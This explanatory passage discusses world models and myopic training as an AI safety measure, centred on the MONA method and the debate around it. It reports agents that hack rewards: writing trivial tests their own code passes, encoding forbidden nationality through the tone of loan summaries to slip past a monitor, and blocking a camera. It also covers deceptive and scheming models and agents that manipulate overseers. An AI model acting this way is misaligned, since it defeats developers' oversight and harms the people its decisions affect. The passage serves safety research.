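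Whether the agent needs a world model when it acts depends on what it stores. Suppose that, in the two warehouses from earlier, a run ends with a reward of 10 at the shelf, 4 at the dock and 0 if the robot gets stuck. In warehouse A, going left from the aisle has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8, and going right has an expected reward of 4.8. A robot that stores only the values of the outcomes needs the transition probabilities to calculate these numbers, but a robot that already stores them as the values of its two actions can pick the larger without knowing the probabilities.

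The second robot is less flexible than the first. If the dock became worth 20 and the shelf worth nothing, the first robot could recalculate immediately, but the second would have to learn new action values. The transition probabilities still matter to the second robot because they determined its stored values. In warehouse B, the same two actions are worth 0.54 and 0.34. Suppose the robot is outside the aisle and must choose between going in and taking a sure reward of 3. With γ = 0.9, going in is worth 6.1 in A and 0.5 in B, so it should go in only in A. It can make this choice using a single stored number, which is a prediction of reward and not a world model.

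### Short searches with learned models

Many modern systems combine a learned model, a value function and a short search. They simulate H steps and choose the actions with the highest

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H),

where s_H is the state after the last simulated step. The value function stands in for everything that happens after that.

TD-MPC2, a control system that Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, plans three steps ahead by default, compared with six for HaM-World. It tries out many short action sequences in its model, takes the first action of a good one, then plans again.

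DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, simulates 15 steps at a time, but only during training. It uses these simulated runs to improve a policy, which then chooses actions without search. When the system acts, its world model still keeps track of what the system has observed.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, trains its model on sequences of five steps. When it plays a game, it searches a tree of possible moves, which can go deeper along promising lines.

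These depths are small compared with the objectives' horizons. With γ = 0.99, the first three steps carry 3% of the total weight on rewards, and the first 15 carry 14%. The value function has to account for the rest. Even with a perfect model, a short search can't fully make up for a bad value function. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the loss when searching H steps ahead is at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, going from one step to three lowers this limit by only 2%.

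Systems like these are therefore not myopic agents, and their success isn't evidence that a short-term objective requires a world model.

Their models also needn't be world models in the theorems' sense. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not the next observation. If the shelf and the dock always led to the same rewards, the model could treat them as the same place without hurting the agent's performance. Dreamer's model also learns to reconstruct observations, so it is more likely to distinguish the two places.

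### Training models on more than the next step

Most learned world models are trained to predict one or a few steps ahead, so the usual measure of their quality is short-sighted even when the agent using them has a long-term objective. *Beyond Myopic World Models* argues that this training weights errors wrongly. One-step training treats all errors alike, but in an environment where small differences grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, an error in the first step of a 20-step simulation changes the final prediction about 32 times as much as an equal error in the last step.

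The direct-prediction model described earlier avoids this because its training scores only the final state, after sequences of up to 100 actions. To check whether the training or the design made the difference, the researchers retrained ADM, an existing model that processes actions one after another, on long sequences. The table gives the average squared error for a simulated walking humanoid.

| Steps ahead | ADM, trained on up to 3 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 steps | Direct prediction, trained on up to 100 steps |
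|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Training on longer sequences accounted for most of the improvement, but it also more than doubled ADM's one-step prediction error. By the theorems' standard, which concerns only single transitions, the retrained version is the worse world model, even though it predicts the distant future much better. The study did not test whether either model led to better control.

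*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared prediction with planning in three versions of a model called LeWorldModel on a navigation task. The largest one-step error was about seven times the smallest. Versions with lower one-step error planned better when the goal was near. When it was further away, the two most accurate versions did worse than choosing actions at random, and the most accurate one did worst. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so one-step accuracy may not explain these results.

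Training on longer action sequences can improve planning as well as prediction. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a model on sequences that gradually became longer, so that it could evaluate plans of different lengths without simulating every step. On long control tasks, the model did 13% better on average than the leading one-step model of its type, with especially large gains on the tasks that required the most planning.

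## Myopic training as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers want to make agents myopic. An agent often has to prepare a harmful trick in advance, for example by covering a camera or making an easy test that it will later have to pass. The preparation usually earns no reward by itself, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it.

The main worry is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step ones. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step. In a multi-step hack, the agent can get the high reward only by combining at least two steps. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which doesn't help if the strategy is too subtle to notice.

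### How MONA works

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Instead of counting all later rewards, it trains the agent to pick the action a in state s that maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No reward passes back from later steps. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI system, but it has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

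This one-step objective includes someone else's foresight, as did the shaped rewards that sent the myopic corridor robot the right way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-run value of the state the action leads to, the agent acts optimally over the whole task. If the approval instead equals the value an expert would get by taking over from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step it picks the action that would be best if the expert handled the rest, and a series of such choices can't be worse than leaving everything to the expert. So MONA can in principle do better than imitating the expert.

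A second theorem concerns the agent's incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the immediate result and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up later rewards, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

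Myopic training removes the incentive to plan multi-step hacks, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent may still carry out such a hack if the preparatory steps happen to score well, or it may have learned a tendency to cheat in earlier training. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent earns 91 in total if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead.

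### Tests, loans and a camera

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same step-by-step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier choices.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code counted ten times as much and depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because otherwise it had little to learn. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, which code could pass without solving the problem. This agent earned more reward than the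 MONA agent but did worse on a hidden set of proper tests. The researchers ran each training method ten times.

The reward for writing tests didn't encourage the MONA agent to cover the whole problem either. MONA only removed the benefit of writing easy tests, so the agent's better tests presumably came from what the model had learned before the experiment.

In the second setting, the agent processed loan applications. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this artificial dataset, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, so an agent could gain a lot by cheating.

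The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than should have been possible without knowing applicants' nationalities, and the monitor rarely penalized it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of "very little disposable income". Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's. The MONA agent did about as well as it could have without the forbidden information.

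The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide things. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used coded language.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can deliver two boxes instead of one. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties can't exceed 0.5, and delivering two boxes always earns a higher total reward than delivering one. The fully myopic agent delivered one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

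Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the original team's released data for neural-network agents in this setting, then tried replacing the exact approval with a learned overseer's approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
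| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that usually fails at everything is unlikely to hack successfully. Heath makes the same point. The learned overseer also combined a classifier for intended behaviour with one for hacking. Training the hacking classifier requires examples that someone has already identified as hacks, but MONA is attractive because it should work when nobody can identify them.

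The original team built a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried some signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 when they could afford to bid high and 0.01 when they couldn't. But they settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so this setting offered no evidence for MONA.

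### The overseer has to predict instead

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that did the task properly. The agent could then choose well without working out where its moves would eventually lead, because the approval already took those consequences into account. MONA moves much of the need for prediction from the agent to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for an overseer to determine its approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

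| How the overseer judges an action | Where the foresight comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task itself | The overseer's predictions | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Estimates how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer's predictions | Rules out good moves the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
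| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality | Observed results | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Simulated results | Much the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Observed results | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The main experiments based approval on estimates of usefulness. In the loan office, the researchers also tested approval based on results. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and they used the outcome to approve or disapprove of the summary. The hack came back, even though the agent's objective was still myopic. The agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it.

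An overseer that observes results needs no world model, but most of the protection is lost. MONA is only useful if the overseer can predict results reasonably well without observing them, though its predictions don't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, fully myopic agents did worse at the task, but even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some longer horizon.

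The drawback is that the agent won't learn strategies its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would learn to play such a move, since a human overseer would have disapproved of it. In Go this would be purely a disadvantage, because winning is exactly what the designers want. But when the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands may be either a brilliant discovery or a way to exploit the flaw.

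MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and more capable agents may require smaller steps.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and advise developers to improve monitoring first. Developers have been moving away from myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over several steps, which rewards early actions for what happens later in the task.

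### Checking what an agent knows

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent as another safety measure. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. Human engineers may be unable to build one for an environment that the agent understands better than they do. Theorem 1 guarantees that they could extract one from any agent that is good enough at long tasks, and Richens and colleagues add that reward hacking is a particular concern with such agents. However, the extracted model would describe only the effects of actions, not the agent's goals.

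The guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that is competent only at one-step goals, because its policy need not contain a world model. But the guarantee depends on the agent's competence, not on how it was trained. If MONA produced an agent that was good at a wide range of deep goals, Theorem 1 would apply to it, even though every training reward covered a single step. This follows from the theorem's assumptions, but nobody seems to have tried it on a MONA agent. The agents in the MONA experiments learned one task each, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

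A myopic agent may also know more than its choices show. In the loan office, the MONA agent might know that a gloomy summary leads to a rejection. Its score for the summary doesn't depend on the decision, so it has no reason to act on that knowledge, and an observer wouldn't detect the knowledge from its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack and still not "choose" to.

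A short-sighted objective therefore limits the goals an agent pursues without limiting its knowledge. A language model has a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training, and would still have it if someone later gave the model a longer-term objective. An overseer would have to examine the model's internal activity to find that knowledge, and Theorem 1 does not help with this.

### Can a myopic system do far-sighted work?

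The idea of making AI systems myopic is older than MONA. Evan Hubinger has been one of its main advocates, and is mostly concerned with deception, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue something else afterwards. Such a model gives up something now to gain more later, which a myopic model shouldn't do.

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger describes a model whose goal concerns only the action it outputs, not that action's effects on the world. For example, it might try to output whatever HCH would say. HCH is an ideal adviser, an imaginary person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on.

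Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that this only hides the problem. Suppose the system has to design a molecular machine that will do something useful over hours or days. The design can't succeed unless something has reasoned about that period, and Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters whether the parts of the system look myopic. Hubinger agreed that the model would have to reason about distant consequences, but said it would do so to work out what HCH would say, not to bring those consequences about.

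Another participant, dxu, replied that an accurate imitation of a deceptive process would be deceptive too, and that an imitation too crude to copy the deception probably wouldn't be useful. Hubinger suggested imitating something that isn't deceptive. HCH might qualify, and a model would have to imitate it because running it directly would be far too slow.

Nobody in this exchange expected a model with a myopic objective to do such work without predicting the world. The participants disagreed about whether a model that predicts so much could keep optimizing only its next output.

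An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode might still not act short-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. But suppose the agent believes that the agents in other episodes reason exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, and it gets 0. The agent might therefore refrain in order to get more reward in the current episode.

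Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. In another version, pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on won't press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has already passed step 1,000. The proposed remedy is a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which agents never cooperate with copies of themselves and never doubt where they are. One commenter doubted that developers could control an AI system's beliefs precisely enough to make this work.

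Training may discourage some of this behaviour. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) points out that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network, works against bargains that lower the immediate reward. This doesn't help once training has finished or if the bargain raises the reward. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that common reinforcement learning methods also push agents towards pressing the button, given suitable training environments, but that uncertainty about the agent's situation remains a concern.

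### Does the training need to be myopic?

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimisation, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training has no inherent advantage. Suppose the overseer's approval M(s, a) equals the true long-run value of each action. An agent that wants approval then has to work out long-run values, just as an ordinary agent does, and may well end up making the same long-term plans. Moreover, any approval function is the true long-run value function for some ordinary reward, namely

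R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. In the three-square corridor, going right is worth 8.1 in the first square and 9 in the second. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, which is the robot's original reward for that move.

Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically, but defended it because small mistakes in approval are less dangerous than small mistakes in an ordinary reward function. An agent will search for any route to a mistaken reward, so a small mistake can make a disastrous strategy the best one available. With approval, an overseer who can see the agent heading for disaster won't approve of the steps that lead there. The formula above doesn't refute this, because in practice people would write down a simple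 reward function and get it slightly wrong, rather than choose the one the formula produces.

The experiments with random errors in Camera Dropbox fit Shah's view, because unreliable approval made fully myopic agents incompetent rather than dishonest. But random errors are an easier case than errors that favour the agent, and an agent that can influence its overseer will look for those.

Ngo thinks myopic training has a problem here. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts one of Ngo's examples, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer that reads the propaganda before judging the plan may be persuaded by it, but one that doesn't can't predict very well how the novel will be received. The information an overseer needs to train a capable agent might therefore also allow the agent to manipulate the overseer.

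The loan office task provides some evidence on both sides. The agent could manipulate the result when approval was based on the frozen model's decisions, but approval that ignored those decisions prevented this, and the agent still made good decisions. However, the task had only two steps, and an overseer needs almost no foresight to tell whether a summary mentions nationality. Ngo's example involves a long project whose value depends on its details, and MONA has not yet been tested on anything like that.

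Ngo also considers the burden on the overseer a serious handicap. It is much easier to see who won a game of Go than to say how good each move was, and having to rate every move could have delayed AlphaGo by years. Shah answered that the overseer could be a slow combination of people and AI systems, more capable than the agent it trains, rather than an unaided human. The agent could then surpass any human while its overseer still understood it. But someone would have to build such an overseer, and Heath's results suggest that even a 4×4 grid needs more than two simple classifiers and a short training run.

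In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond its training episodes, even when the episodes are short, if their purpose is to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval rewards actions for their long-term usefulness, so it could have this effect. The experiments measured the agents' behaviour, so they can't show what goals the agents had.

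### Predictors that don't rig their own questions

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski approaches myopia from the theory of learning, asking why a system trained to predict the world doesn't learn to make the world easier to predict. If answering one question slightly worse made the next much easier, the system's total error would fall, so one might expect training to encourage this.

Demski's explanation is that training usually judges each answer separately. It weakens the parts of the network that made the first answer worse, even if they also made the second question easier. When the second answer is better, training strengthens the parts that produced it, including those that did nothing to make the question easier. Parts that are strengthened this way without being weakened for the first answer should gradually displace the others. Reinforcement learning over many steps is different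 because it explicitly credits earlier actions with later success.

This fits the earlier finding that training rewards a transformer for preparing internally to predict later tokens, but not for steering the text towards tokens that are easier to predict.

The argument is informal, and *Partial Agency* drew several objections. Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that a capable predictor might develop the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its error. It could then overwrite the number with an output that exploits a software flaw. This would take only one step, so judging each answer separately wouldn't prevent it. Another participant thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complicated understanding of the computer the model runs on. Hubinger suggested that a far-sighted model might give myopic answers during training to deceive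 its trainers.

Demski's later post *Myopia Mythology* goes further and says "A world-model is myopic!" Demski means that a world model answers each question as accurately as it can, regardless of how the answer will be used or how it will affect later questions. An agent with long-term plans needs a component like this, because predictions adjusted to suit some further purpose would be unreliable.

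Demski treats the world model as the myopic part of a far-sighted agent, whereas the usual question is whether a myopic agent needs a world model. This use of "myopic" is looser than the one in Theorem 2, since a world model has no actions to choose.

*Myopia Mythology* also claims that far-sighted agents should prefer to delegate to very myopic systems, which are easier to control. One commenter wanted a more rigorous argument and noted that people sometimes prefer officials who can make exceptions over those who only follow rules. Another pointed out that the arrangement can be reversed, as in science, where people pursue money, status and power over many years but institutions are supposed to turn their efforts into an accurate picture of the world.

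Some safety proposals would do without long-term planning. Richens and colleagues mention plans for passive "oracles", which are essentially world models that answer questions and never act. An oracle might have no long-term aims, but anyone who connected it to a planner and a long-term goal would have most of what they needed to build an agent that has such aims.
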